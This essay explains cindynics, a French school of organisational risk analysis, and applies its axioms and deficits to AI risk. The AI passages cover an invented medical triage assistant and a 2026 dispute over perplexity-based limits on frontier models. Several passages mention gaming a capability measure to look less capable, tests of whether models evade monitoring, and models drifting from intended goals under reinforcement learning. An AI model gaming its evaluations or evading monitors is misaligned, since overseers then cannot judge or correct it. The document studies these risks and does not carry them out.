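# Cindynics, the French science of danger, and the analysis of AI risk

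## What cindynics is and where it came from

Cindynics (in French *les cindyniques*) is a school of risk analysis that studies how dangerous situations build up within and between organisations. A group of French executives, engineers and researchers launched it at a conference in Paris in December 1987 and named it after *kindunos*, Greek for danger. Analysts who use it focus less on the equipment that failed than on the people and organisations around it. They examine what each of them lacks and where they disagree, often without knowing it. In *Cindynic concepts*, Planchette (2014) describes the aim as making hazards perceptible so that they can be identified. He includes intangible hazards, such as those that come from beliefs, values and subjects an organisation avoids. The French name is a plural, "the sciences of danger", because the founders borrowed from probability theory, insurance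 mathematics, psychology, sociology and many other fields.

### The accidents that parts and operators did not explain

Three major accidents happened within a year and a half. A pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas over the city in December 1984, the space shuttle Challenger broke up after launch in January 1986, and a nuclear reactor at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union exploded that April. Each accident involved a failed component or a mistaken operator. On Challenger, a rubber seal stiffened in the cold. But the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster had argued against going ahead, and managers overruled them. A better seal would not have fixed the way that decision was made.

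*Cindyniques, la science du danger*, a collective book that Guy Planchette brought out in English in 2021 and in French in 2022, divides the field's history into stages. From 1950 to about 1970, researchers worked on equipment, largely because the new electronics in weapons and telecommunications kept failing. After a run of disasters, including the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England and the dioxin leak at Seveso in Italy, they added operator error to their list of causes. From 1986, a team around Georges-Yves Kervern, an engineer who worked in industry and later in insurance, studied a series of industrial, natural and domestic accidents and concluded that equipment failure and operator error together did not account for them.

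They took the word "deficit", which is still the method's central term, from a comparison with medicine. Gaps, vagueness and ambiguity arise in any organisation, and an accident becomes more likely when the organisation has no defence against them, much as an infection takes hold in a body with an immune deficiency. James Reason, the British psychologist of human error, used nearly the same image. Planchette quotes him as saying that every man-made system carries latent failures, as a body carries pathogens, and that its defences deal with most of them. The analyst therefore looks for standing weaknesses first and for the trigger afterwards.

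Planchette's book also offers a weaker, statistical argument. The rates of fatal accidents and passenger deaths on scheduled flights fell from 1987 until about 2003 and then levelled off. The book takes the plateau as the limit of what technical and human-factors work can achieve, and concludes that the remaining causes must lie in how people organise the work. That may be true, but this is only one industry, and we cannot tell from the plateau alone what caused it. The case studies are better evidence because the organisational failings are at least visible in them.

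### Lagadec's "major technological risk"

The central idea is older than the three disasters. Guarnieri and Trink, in the *Annales des Mines* (2003), credit the French political scientist Patrick Lagadec with the concept of "major technological risk" in 1979, the year his article *Le défi du risque technologique majeur* (1979) appeared in the journal *Futuribles*. According to the library record, his book *Le risque technologique majeur* (1981) was published by Pergamon Press and originated as a doctoral thesis at Grenoble. Planchette's book dates it to 1987, but that cannot be right, because the English translation, *Major technological risk* (1982), had already appeared by then.

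Lagadec wrote *Le risque technologique majeur* before Bhopal and Chernobyl. He drew on Seveso, the grounding of the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* in March 1978, and the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania a year later. He regarded these largely as warnings. After Seveso, he reports, some officials wondered in private whether they would have to evacuate Milan.

He used "major technological risk" to mean a threat from industrial activity, especially a sudden one, that extends beyond the industrial site and can affect hundreds of thousands of people and even their descendants. Cindynics later adopted two of his claims. The first is that every catastrophe results from a combination of factors, ranging from mechanics through company management and land-use planning to a society's choices about technology and ways of living, rather than from a simple technical or human failure. The second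 is that the usual method of dividing a problem among specialists and adding up their answers fails here, because what matters is how the parts affect one another.

### From a conference to a working method

In October 1986 the journal *Annales des Mines* devoted a whole issue to major technological risks. Early the next year ACADI, an association of senior executives that Kervern chaired, began bringing together experts from the chemical, nuclear, aviation and oil industries. ACADI then organised a colloquium with a trade magazine and the insurer UAP, held at UNESCO in Paris on 7 and 8 December 1987. According to Planchette's book, 1,475 people from 13 countries attended, representing 30 industrial sectors, 320 companies and 90 universities or research centres. Seven commissions covered subjects including large complex systems, accidents in the home, insurance and the public perception of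 risk. At the closing session the participants promised to name the new discipline and have it taught across Europe. A European Institute of Cindynics opened in Paris in January 1990.

This was a meeting of practitioners. Kervern (2005), in *Emergence et histoire des cindyniques*, traces the field to the daily work of company risk managers, with the theory coming later. At seminars in Aix-en-Provence in 1989 and 1992, he connected the work to writers on complexity such as Herbert Simon and Edgar Morin, and to Mioara Mugur-Schächter's formal theory of description. *Mémorial G Y Kervern*, an obituary from MCX, the French complexity network to which he belonged, lists his main books: *L'Archipel du danger* (1991, with Patrick Rubise), *La Culture Réseau* (1993), *Éléments fondamentaux des cindyniques* (1995), and a volume on psychological risk (1996, with three co-authors). By the time he died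 in December 2008, others had applied the concepts to public health, the family and city life, and, after September 2001, to deliberate threats.

Few readers found the books easy, because the vocabulary was strange and the philosophy heavy (Kervern's 2005 paper devotes several pages to Derrida). The Institut pour la maîtrise des risques (IMdR), a French professional institute for risk management of which Planchette is honorary chairman, therefore set up a working group to make cindynics accessible to everyone. The institute was already involved in the subject, and Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical encyclopaedia, lists 45 issues of its cindynics newsletter. The group's engineers, safety professionals, teachers and researchers met on five afternoons a year between 2013 and 2017. They simplified the terminology and tested the method on Bhopal and then on other accidents, but did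 not succeed with a case in which no accident had yet happened. Planchette's book collects the results, with worked studies of Bhopal, the gangway of the liner *Queen Mary 2* and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig.

### The vocabulary, at a swimming pool

A municipal swimming pool is enough to illustrate the main terms.

*Danger* is a potential for harm. The deep end of a pool is a danger even when the building is locked and empty. *Risk* is the likelihood and severity of harm once someone is exposed to the danger, so the risk of drowning starts when children get into the water. André Lannoy, the IMdR vice-president who wrote the preface to Planchette's book, insists that there is no risk without exposure. Engineers outside France make the same distinction, usually calling danger a "hazard". *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, applies it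 to stored energy, which can be a major hazard while the remaining risk stays under control, provided there are reliable barriers.

Cindynics takes the *situation* as its unit of study. A situation is a set of activities and actors within stated limits of time and space, such as a swimming pool and its changing rooms on Saturday from two to six, with the staff, the parents and a visiting school class. Whoever does the study must decide whether to include the town council that pays the staff, and this choice affects what the study can find. An *actor* is a person or organisation that takes part, such as the lifeguard on duty. Kervern more often writes of actor networks, which are groups whose relations shape the situation. The lifeguards, their supervisor and the rota office would form an actor network.

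A *deficit* is a gap between what an observer finds in an actor or organisation and what an ideal or a benchmark requires. For example, there is a deficit if a pool's rules call for three lifeguards and only two are on duty. A list of deficits is only as good as the benchmark used, because if the manager changes the rule to require two lifeguards, the deficit disappears but the pool is no safer.

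A *dissonance* is a divergence between actors. For example, parents may believe that the lifeguards are watching the toddlers, while the lifeguards believe that the parents are. Both groups may be following their own rules, so an inspector who examined each group separately would find nothing wrong. Kervern took the word from the psychologist Leon Festinger, whose "cognitive dissonance" is a conflict within one mind, and applied it to divergences between groups. He thought dissonance could also be useful, because open disagreement helps people think about the danger they share.

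Deficits and dissonances together contribute to a situation's *propensity*, its tendency to turn into an accident. The term comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Kervern describes propensity as a function defined on the situation, with the deficits and dissonances as its parameters. The 2005 paper gives no formula, no units and no way of weighing one deficit against another, so it is safer to take Kervern to mean only that more gaps and more hidden disagreements make a situation more dangerous.

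### The quarrel with probability and severity

Most risk managers describe a possible event with two numbers, its probability and the severity of its consequences. *Current Risk Management and its Shortcomings*, an appendix to the English edition of Planchette's book, describes the usual procedure under ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management. The analyst estimates both numbers for each event the organisation fears and combines them into a level of risk. Each event can be plotted as a point on a chart with probability *p* on one axis and severity *g* (for *gravité*) on the other.

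Cindynicists argue that two dimensions are too few to describe an organisation. Its members have goals that partly agree and partly conflict, and they influence one another in feedback loops, so cause and effect don't follow a simple sequence. Cindynics therefore uses five dimensions to describe each actor: data, models, goals, rules and values.

As it stands, the argument proves too little. A defender of the chart can reply that *p* and *g* were never meant to describe an organisation, and that they summarise the outcome of an analysis that can be as rich as anyone likes. The appendix also appeals to quantum theory, on the ground that the theory revealed invisible aspects of matter, but this is at best an analogy and supports no conclusion about companies.

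The founders' own examples contain a better version of the objection. Kervern's favourite is the *Titanic*, whose captain, as he tells it, denied the danger of icebergs because dogma held the ship to be unsinkable. Anyone who shared that belief would have put the probability of sinking near zero, and the chart would have looked reassuring because it does not record the beliefs behind the numbers. Lagadec has a case where the numbers were available and made no difference. A large reinsurance company put the chance of an extreme earthquake at Tokyo at about one per cent a year and the damage at 200 billion dollars, an expected loss of two billion dollars a year. Gas tankers went on entering the bay, and Kawasaki kept fuel tanks that could not withstand a major earthquake. Even if the analysts did their job and the decision-makers failed to do theirs, a cindynic analyst would include the decision-makers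 in the description as part of the danger.

Still, the two numbers help managers rank dangers, whereas cindynics is so far better suited to finding them. Lannoy, who is friendly to the method, says decision support appears to be its weak point. A manager with a table of deficits and dissonances has no measure of how likely or how large the consequences are, and may overspend on one problem while doing too little about another. Lannoy wants the method to move towards quantification.

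Cindynics also departs less from ordinary practice than its rhetoric suggests. *Understanding Cindynics*, the first chapter of the English edition, points out that any current risk study already begins by searching for hazards, and presents cindynics as consistent with that order of work. The common French method breaks an installation into subsystems and looks for hazards in each one, whereas cindynics adds a search for hazards among the actors.

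### The steps of a study

In Planchette's book the work goes roughly in this order:

1. Set the limits of the situation: the period, the area, the context and the actor networks.
2. Collect material from interviews, documents and the record of earlier incidents, which the French call *retour d'expérience* (learning from experience), and sort it by content.
3. Describe each actor on the five-dimension grid, which the literature calls the "hyperspace of danger".
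4. Compare each description with a benchmark and note the deficits, including any of ten organisational failings that recur across major accidents.
5. Compare the actors with one another and note the dissonances.
6. Put both sets of findings into tables, from which a decision-maker chooses what to reduce.

Lannoy compares the procedure to a HAZOP study, a chemical industry method in which a team goes through a plant and asks what would happen if each flow or temperature departed from its design value. He sees one advantage over a conventional risk analysis, which describes a single moment and has to be repeated as conditions change. A cindynic situation covers a period of time, so a single study can reveal a slow drift.

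### What exists on AI

"AI risk" is a loose term. Here it means the likelihood and severity of harm, at any scale, from building or using AI systems. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two routes to the largest harms. One is a single decisive event, and the other is an accumulation of smaller harms that wears down a society's resilience until some trigger causes collapse. The second route resembles Kervern's propensity, in which weaknesses build up before anything visibly breaks, though no published source makes this comparison. Analysts using a "sociotechnical" framework look for AI harm in the people, organisations and rules around a system as well as in the system itself. Cindynics would count as such a framework if it were applied to AI, but nobody has done this.

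Apparently nobody has published a cindynic study of an AI system, an AI company or an AI incident. French and English searches up to December 2026 found none, but search engines handle the term badly, and the searches did not cover the contents of HAL, the French open research archive, or the IMdR's own collection, so a paper may exist there. The most likely place to find one is the IMdR's Lambda Mu 25 congress, held in Grenoble from 28 September to 1 October 2026. Its theme was artificial and human intelligence in risk management, according to MIAI Cluster (2026), one of its sponsors.

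Two works come close to connecting cindynics with AI risk. Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed risk assessment techniques from other safety-critical industries that AI companies could adopt. For identifying risks, they discuss scenario analysis, the fishbone method (a diagram of causes branching off a spine) and risk taxonomies. They do not include cindynics, which would belong in that group. In *Pourquoi l'alignement des intelligences artificielles est-il le miroir de nos propres faiblesses*, Jean-Baptiste (2025) compares the problem of AI systems that pursue the wrong objectives with the misalignments between individuals, teams, strategies and values in companies. This is very close to the idea of dissonance, but the abstract does not mention cindynics. Anyone who applies the method to AI therefore has to work from the industrial cases, with no earlier attempt to compare against.

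## The seven axioms and how they set the bounds of a study

A cindynic study starts with someone deciding what to include. Kervern set out the principles for that decision, and for much of what follows it, in the paper he gave at Cerisy in Normandy in 2005. He calls them axioms. In close paraphrase they are:

1. *Relativity.* How an actor perceives and estimates danger depends on the actor's position in a situation. Four things delimit the situation: the number of actor networks, the edges of those networks, the time horizon and the area.
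2. *Conventionality.* Measures of risk are conventions between actors.
3. *Teleology.* Actors' goals naturally contradict one another, and organising a network consists in making the goals explicit and ranking them.
4. *Ambiguity.* Perceptions and estimates of danger are open to ambiguity about data, models, goals, rules and values.
5. *Transformation.* Incidents, accidents and catastrophes are symptoms that reveal these ambiguities, and they transform the situation.
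6. *Crisis.* A crisis is a disorganisation of actor networks, and its antidote is the emergency organisation of networks.
7. *Ago-antagonism.* Every interaction or intervention has one component that reduces danger and another that produces it.

### Where the list came from

Kervern arrived at the seven axioms in stages. He started from the work of Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations decide with limited information, and of two French writers he calls Simon's disciples, Jean-Louis Le Moigne and Edgar Morin. Le Moigne defended constructivism, the view that people build their knowledge by acting and making models, rather than simply by observing the world. Kervern adapted the principles of constructivism to networks, which gave him eight axioms, including the claims that time runs one way, that an action can produce itself, and that a network stores and processes information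 in symbols.

From these he drew five principles of collective reasoning, which he called *réson*, a pun on *raison* (reason) and *réseau* (network). Pascal had called man a *roseau pensant* (thinking reed), and Kervern wanted a *réseau pensant* (thinking network). He got the present list by applying the five principles to danger.

Kervern holds that only the actors in a network, working together, can describe its situation. This idea comes from the earlier stage but still matters in practice. Taken literally, it rules out any study an outsider makes from documents, which is all that most people could do for an AI company. On a milder reading, the outsider's study is a draft for the actors to correct.

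The other source is the physicist Mioara Mugur-Schächter, who developed a general theory of description out of quantum mechanics. A physicist has to prepare a particle in some state before measuring it, and the result depends on both the preparation and the measurement. Mugur-Schächter extended these two steps to descriptions of any kind. The describer first makes a cut-out (*découpe*), which fixes what the object is, and then applies a gaze (*regard*), which is a set number of aspects to examine. In cindynics the situation is the cut-out and the five dimensions are the aspects. Kervern gives the example of medicine, where the cut-out is children in paediatrics and old people in geriatrics, though a doctor may take the same measurements in both.

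Because physicists can describe particles that nobody can perceive, Kervern also hoped that analysts could describe dangers too large and complex to perceive. This is only an analogy, since a second laboratory can repeat a measurement on a particle, but nobody can check an analyst's reading of a company's values in the same way. The two steps are useful even without the analogy, because they require analysts to declare what they cut out before reporting what they found. Kervern thought this so important that he called a danger study made without these tools a danger in itself.

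### Drawing the limits of a situation

The limits of a study can determine what counts as a cause. In Kervern's example, a flood looks like a natural event if the study covers only the rain and the river. If the analyst adds the planning office and goes back to the year it let people build on the riverbed, the flood looks partly like the result of a decision.

Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Concepts* places every situation within an "observation perimeter", which sets the time frame, the history and the elements of context that ISO 31000 recommends. Any competent risk manager therefore already draws a boundary. Kervern also requires the analyst to count the actor networks and say where each one ends.

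In an invented case, a company develops an AI assistant that reads the messages patients send to their doctors' surgeries and sorts them into urgent and routine. Forty surgeries buy it. Two analysts study the deployment with equal care but set different bounds for their studies.

| Parameter | Narrow study | Wide study |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | One: the developer | Four: the developer, the surgeries, the health regulator and the patients |
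| Edges of the networks | The research, product and safety teams | Also receptionists, nurses, and patients who never send a message |
| Time horizon | First tests to launch | First tests to two years after launch |
| Area | The developer's offices and servers | The whole country |

The narrow study may find many faults, for example that almost all the test messages were in fluent English, or that a product manager can waive a failed test without telling the safety team. The developer could correct both within a month. The developer will also tell the analyst that a nurse rereads every message marked routine, but she will not hear from the surgeries, which bought the assistant so that no nurse would have to. Nor will she learn that some surgeries have since laid off their receptionists, that patients now type "chest pain" to get a quick answer, or that the regulator registered the assistant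 as office software and so receives no incident reports. More careful interviews would not uncover these facts, because they lie outside the limits she set.

The wide study can catch all of this, but it hides differences within each network. An analyst studying four networks will probably give the developer a single set of goals, which leaves out the disagreement between its product and safety teams. Treating "the patients" as one network likewise groups people who describe symptoms well with people who don't. He could split the networks up, but the work grows quickly, because *n* actors form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and each pair needs comparing on five dimensions. Four networks give 6 pairs and 30 comparisons. If he treats each surgery as a separate actor, he has 43 actors, 903 pairs and 4,515 comparisons. He will almost certainly group the surgeries together again, and the study will then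 miss the one that is badly run.

Self-interest can also affect the choice. Kervern observes that groups push an unpleasant danger outwards, feeling safe inside and believing that it concerns other people. A developer who commissions the narrow study can do this without being dishonest, because anything that goes wrong in a surgery then counts as the customer's misuse of the product.

Kervern lists families of possible cut-outs, from the individual and the couple through the company, the street and the river basin to the planet and even the cosmos, but he gives no rule for choosing where to stop. A workable rule, which is not his, would be to include everyone whose behaviour an included actor relies on for safety. The developer relies on the nurses, so the study would include the surgeries. If there is money for it, an analyst could also do both studies and compare them, which Kervern, following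 Mugur-Schächter, calls meta-description.

### Perplexity, a measure under negotiation

If measures of risk are conventions, an analyst should ask of any number that sets a limit who chose it, what it leaves out, and who would have preferred a different one. Two AI companies argued publicly over such a number in November and December 2026.

Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, wants AI developers to compare their models by perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's own measurements as a first step. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. The model goes through the text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives every possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, the loss is

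*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and the perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Developers take the measurement after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman took up the broader idea on 30 November. They want safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

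Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, and scores 137. A limit at 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores twelve points higher.

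Kaplan also objects that a lab could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). He expects a limit on pretraining to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models depart from what people intended.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming perplexity as a measure. A model that never produces the letter Z gives some of the tokens in an ordinary text a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would notice that, but it is harder to say what the auditor should do if a company changes how it divides text into tokens, or trains a model to predict several tokens at once, because either might be an honest engineering choice. Mowshowitz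 (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that different tokenisers and training data produce different scores even without gaming. Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their two curves are comparable.

Much of this supports Kervern. Perplexity measures prediction, and it would stand for danger only because the labs had agreed to treat it that way. As Larsen and his co-authors note, Pachocki's proposal also names no one to rule on disputed measurements.

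Kaplan, however, uses facts about o3 and GPT-4.5 to show that this agreement would stop the wrong model, and his argument would make no sense if measures were only conventions. Once the text and the tokeniser are fixed, a model's loss is a fact that a second lab could check. The defensible version of the axiom is that people choose what to measure and can choose badly. That applies to Kaplan's alternative too. He would add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how far AI speeds up AI research, and someone would have to decide which tests go into each. Lorica, who works for neither company, also wants attention to monitoring and to AI's share of development work in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), so there may be more agreement about what the yardstick leaves out than about the yardstick itself.

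### Conflicting goals and unclear terms

People who disagree about a measure often want different things. In the surgery case, the developer wants its contracts renewed, the surgeries want to save staff time, and the patients want an answer. An analyst who follows the axiom of teleology writes these goals down and checks whether the actors have agreed on an order of priority. If they haven't, a receptionist will improvise one when the surgery is busy.

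For ambiguity, Kervern borrowed an idea from the Stanford risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, who had to model earthquakes in the United States when experts considered the available models out of date. His second example is mad cow disease, where governments had to act while the cause was still largely unexplained. Nobody could have resolved those ambiguities by asking around, but a question is enough to resolve others, such as whether "routine" means an answer within a day or within a week. The analyst looks for both kinds in each actor's data, models, goals, rules and values. Kervern does not separate them, but the distinction is useful because only the first kind needs research.

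### Accidents, crises and remedies

Kervern treats an accident as an operator that turns one situation into another, just as a mathematical operator turns one object into another. Suppose that a patient of one of the forty surgeries reports a heart attack and waits three days for a reply. Until then the developer believed that nurses were checking the routine messages, and the nurses believed that the assistant did not need checking. Afterwards both know that nobody checked. The surgery has a new rule, the regulator has opened a file and some patients have gone back to phoning, so a study made the week before the accident no longer describes the situation.

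The analyst therefore dates every description and makes a new one after each serious incident. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Notion of situation* gives the aim of the cindynic approach as comparing situations at two different dates, which helps to identify the events that led from one to the other. Kervern bases learning from experience on the same axiom.

Accidents are unintended transformations, while prevention and crisis management are deliberate ones, which Kervern calls "cold" and "hot" respectively. Under his axiom of crisis, an analyst looks at the links between people. On an ordinary day, the analyst can ask who would notice if the assistant began marking every message as routine at two in the morning, whom they would call, and whether those people have ever spoken.

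The word "ago-antagonism" comes from systems theory. *Vers un langage pour exprimer la complexité* credits the idea to Bernard-Weil in 1975. Kervern compares it to the Greek *pharmakon*, a drug that is both remedy and poison. The analyst looks for the danger in each proposed remedy. For example, if the surgeries tell their nurses to reread everything, the resulting backlog may delay the urgent messages too.

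A limit on perplexity would have a similar drawback. Larsen and colleagues expect that labs under such a limit would keep discovering better training methods without using them. Someone could steal the methods, or a company that broke the agreement could apply them all at once and catch up quickly. They support the limit anyway, because the delay may do more good than the faster progress later does harm. An analyst applying Kervern's axiom would have found the stockpile of unused methods, but the axiom doesn't cover the size of either effect, which the decision depends on.

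### Axioms or rules of method?

In logic, axioms are starting statements from which others follow by fixed rules. The philosopher of logic Vernant (2011) writes that axiomatisation partly consists of replacing vague notions with symbols that each have one meaning. Kervern's list does little of this. One axiom concerns "danger" and the next "risk", but the list defines neither. It includes no rules of inference, and the 2005 paper proves no theorem. When Kervern writes that an axiom "founds" something, he means that it introduces a concept, as the axiom of relativity introduces the concept of the situation.

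A few conclusions can be derived from the axioms. Every intervention produces some danger, and prevention is an intervention, so prevention produces some danger. So does a cindynic study, since managers who receive a reassuring report may stop looking for dangers. These deductions are valid, but each only applies one axiom to a case. A more interesting attempt derives the axiom of conventionality from the axiom of relativity. If every actor's estimate of a danger depends on the actor's position, then a common figure can come only from agreement, which is nearly what conventionality states. But this requires the extra premise that nothing except the actors' estimates could settle the figure, and that premise is false wherever there are good records of deaths and injuries.

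Two of the seven axioms are false if read as claims about the world that hold in every case. Goals do not always conflict. For example, the parents and lifeguards at a swimming pool all want the children to stay alive. Some accidents also reveal no ambiguity, as when mountaineers who knew and accepted the odds of an avalanche die in one.

The axiom of relativity is a truism if it means only that people in different positions see different things. If it means that no estimate is better than another, then the *Titanic* captain's view of icebergs was as good as anyone's, which Kervern clearly did not believe. The axiom of ambiguity is hard to refute because some point is always unclear. The axiom of ago-antagonism is also hard to refute, because a patient critic can find some harm in any measure. The axiom of crisis is closer to a definition, and an odd one, because it implies that a company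 is not in crisis when its plant burns down if its staff stay in perfect contact.

The seven axioms make more sense as rules of method, which have to be useful but can have exceptions. Looking for the danger in a remedy is worthwhile even if there sometimes isn't one. A good safety engineer would probably do that anyway, and would ask about conflicting goals too. Relativity is the rule most likely to change a study, because it requires the analyst to state four choices that a reader can then dispute.

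## The ten systemic deficits of an organisation

After setting the limits of a situation, the analyst looks for deficits. For an organisation as a whole, the benchmark is a fixed list of ten failings that, according to the founders of cindynics, recur in major accidents. No manager can change this list, whereas a manager can weaken a local benchmark such as the swimming pool's rule about lifeguards. Each failing is called a *déficit systémique cindynogène* (DSC) in French. *Cindynogène* means "producing danger", and *systémique* means that the failing belongs to the whole organisation rather than to one team or employee. The English edition of Planchette's book, *Cindynics, the science of danger* (2021), abbreviates the name to CSD.

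Lannoy sorts the ten deficits into three groups in his preface to *Cindyniques, la science du danger*. Four are cultural: belief in infallibility, oversimplification, self-centredness and failure to communicate. Two are organisational: putting production before safety, and diluted responsibility. The other four are managerial: no learning from experience, no cindynic procedure, insufficient knowledge, and no preparation for a crisis.

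### From accidents to a list

Kervern's team worked backwards from the accidents it had studied. *L'archipel du danger* (Kervern and Rubise, 1991) gives an early account of this work. Planchette later listed a longer series of accidents, including the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the explosion at the AZF chemical factory in Toulouse (2001) and Deepwater Horizon (2010). Analyses of the last two can only be later applications of the founders' ideas.

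This is induction, which Franck Guarnieri, of the École des Mines in Paris, describes as starting from particular facts that occur together and inferring how probable it is that they will do so again. But the founders chose organisations that had suffered accidents. If nine in ten of those put production before safety, we still need to know how many accident-free organisations do the same. The sociologist Mathilde Bourrier (2003) argues that researchers must also study dangerous organisations on ordinary days, when their good performance stands out. Until someone compares how common the ten deficits are in organisations with and without accidents, they are only suspected causes.

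A single deficit is unlikely to cause a disaster on its own. Nicolet (2008), in *Major risks and accidents*, examined six major disasters and found that each began when the system was already running in a degraded state. Each also needed several causes of different origins, whether organisational, technical, procedural, human or environmental. He concludes that nobody can guarantee a faultless organisation, so it is better to build one that notices drift early.

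The word "deficit" comes from a comparison with immune deficiency, which has a flaw that affects how an analyst should read the list. An immune deficiency is a weakened defence, but Planchette's book uses "deficit" for the pathogens, which are an organisation's gaps and ambiguities. The ten items include both pathogens and weakened defences. Production pressure generates trouble, as a pathogen does, whereas an organisation that doesn't learn from its incidents lacks a defence. A company under heavy pressure may still correct itself if it learns quickly, and a company that learns nothing may last for years if little tests it. The combination is worse than either alone, so an analyst who only counts deficits will misjudge both companies.

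### The four cultural deficits

*Belief in infallibility* is the conviction that a serious accident cannot happen here. According to Kervern, the captain of the *Titanic* held it openly, but it can take a milder form in which nobody claims that failure is impossible. One cause of the Challenger accident, according to Bourrier, was a wish to believe that the shuttle programme had passed its experimental stage. NASA had declared the shuttle operational in 1982, after four flights. People who regard a vehicle as operational tend to treat damage to a seal as a maintenance problem, whereas on an experimental vehicle it would be a reason to stop. Kervern describes this condition with the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy's phrase that we do not believe what we know.

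*Oversimplification* means managing a complicated system by a single indicator or explanation. The operators at Three Mile Island had learned to judge the amount of water in the reactor's cooling system by the level in one tank, the pressuriser. In March 1979 a valve stuck open and water escaped, but the level in the tank stayed high, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

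Investigators can oversimplify too. Some experts called the Chernobyl operators "sloppy", which Bourrier considers both true and false. The operators did break safety rules, but an investigator who stops there has not asked why they broke them so regularly.

*Self-centredness* (in French *nombrilisme*, or navel-gazing) means that an organisation trusts its own knowledge and discounts what outsiders tell it. In 1963 a local council engineer in south Wales wrote to the National Coal Board about the danger from the coal waste it was tipping above the school at Aberfan. The Board kept tipping, and in October 1966 the tip slid onto the school and nearby houses, killing 144 people, 116 of them children.

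*Failure to communicate* means that a warning does not get through, or gets through in a form that nobody can use. This differs from Aberfan, where the warning arrived and the Board disregarded it. According to Bourrier, the engineers who designed the shuttle's boosters found it hard to voice a doubt they could not quantify, because NASA accepted only numbers in its technical briefings. They had few cold-weather flights to calculate from, so their most important concern was the hardest to express. NASA held enough meetings that an auditor who counted them would have found nothing wrong.

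### Production before safety

An organisation has this deficit if it routinely puts output before safety when the two conflict. Bourrier's account of Chernobyl shows how this can happen without anyone being reckless. Spare parts were rationed and money was short, but the operators made it a point of honour to meet their deadlines and show that the plant could supply the grid. They could often do so only by breaking safety rules. Bourrier calls breaches that the organisation itself makes unavoidable "necessary violations", a term from James Reason. Lannoy names production pressure as a main factor in the Deepwater Horizon accident.

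Two people who left leading AI companies in autumn 2026 made accusations close to this. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, as the Center for AI Safety (September 2026) reported in *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026), in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*

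Both had seen their companies from inside, and Robinson had worked where safety findings are weighed against release dates. But people who resign are not a representative sample of the staff, and fear of what AI may do later is not evidence that a company is neglecting safety now. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, as the same newsletter reported, but still judged current models to be low-risk. An auditor would want to see particular decisions: which test the safety staff asked for, which launch date it threatened, and whether the company gave up the test or moved the date.

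The best evidence on the other side is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026). He announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, so that it could improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities.

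This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic always puts production first. Sceptics can point to how small the effect was. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. But the deficit concerns how a company ranks its goals, and the six weeks matter more for judging that than the change in when the danger arrives.

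A more serious doubt is that Amodei, who made the decision, runs the whole company, including the part that sells models, and can reverse the delay as easily as he announced it. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic's safety staff could impose a delay over an executive's objection. Robinson's complaint was about OpenAI, so nothing Anthropic does can answer it. The public evidence is therefore too limited to show whether either company has the deficit.

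The resignations may also change what an auditor finds later. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave. If many do, the companies will lose some of the people most likely to object to a rushed launch, and an auditor may mistake the lack of objections for a lack of problems. Bengio may still be right, since leaving also puts pressure on a company, but an analyst applying Kervern's axiom of ago-antagonism would look for both effects.

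### Diluted responsibility

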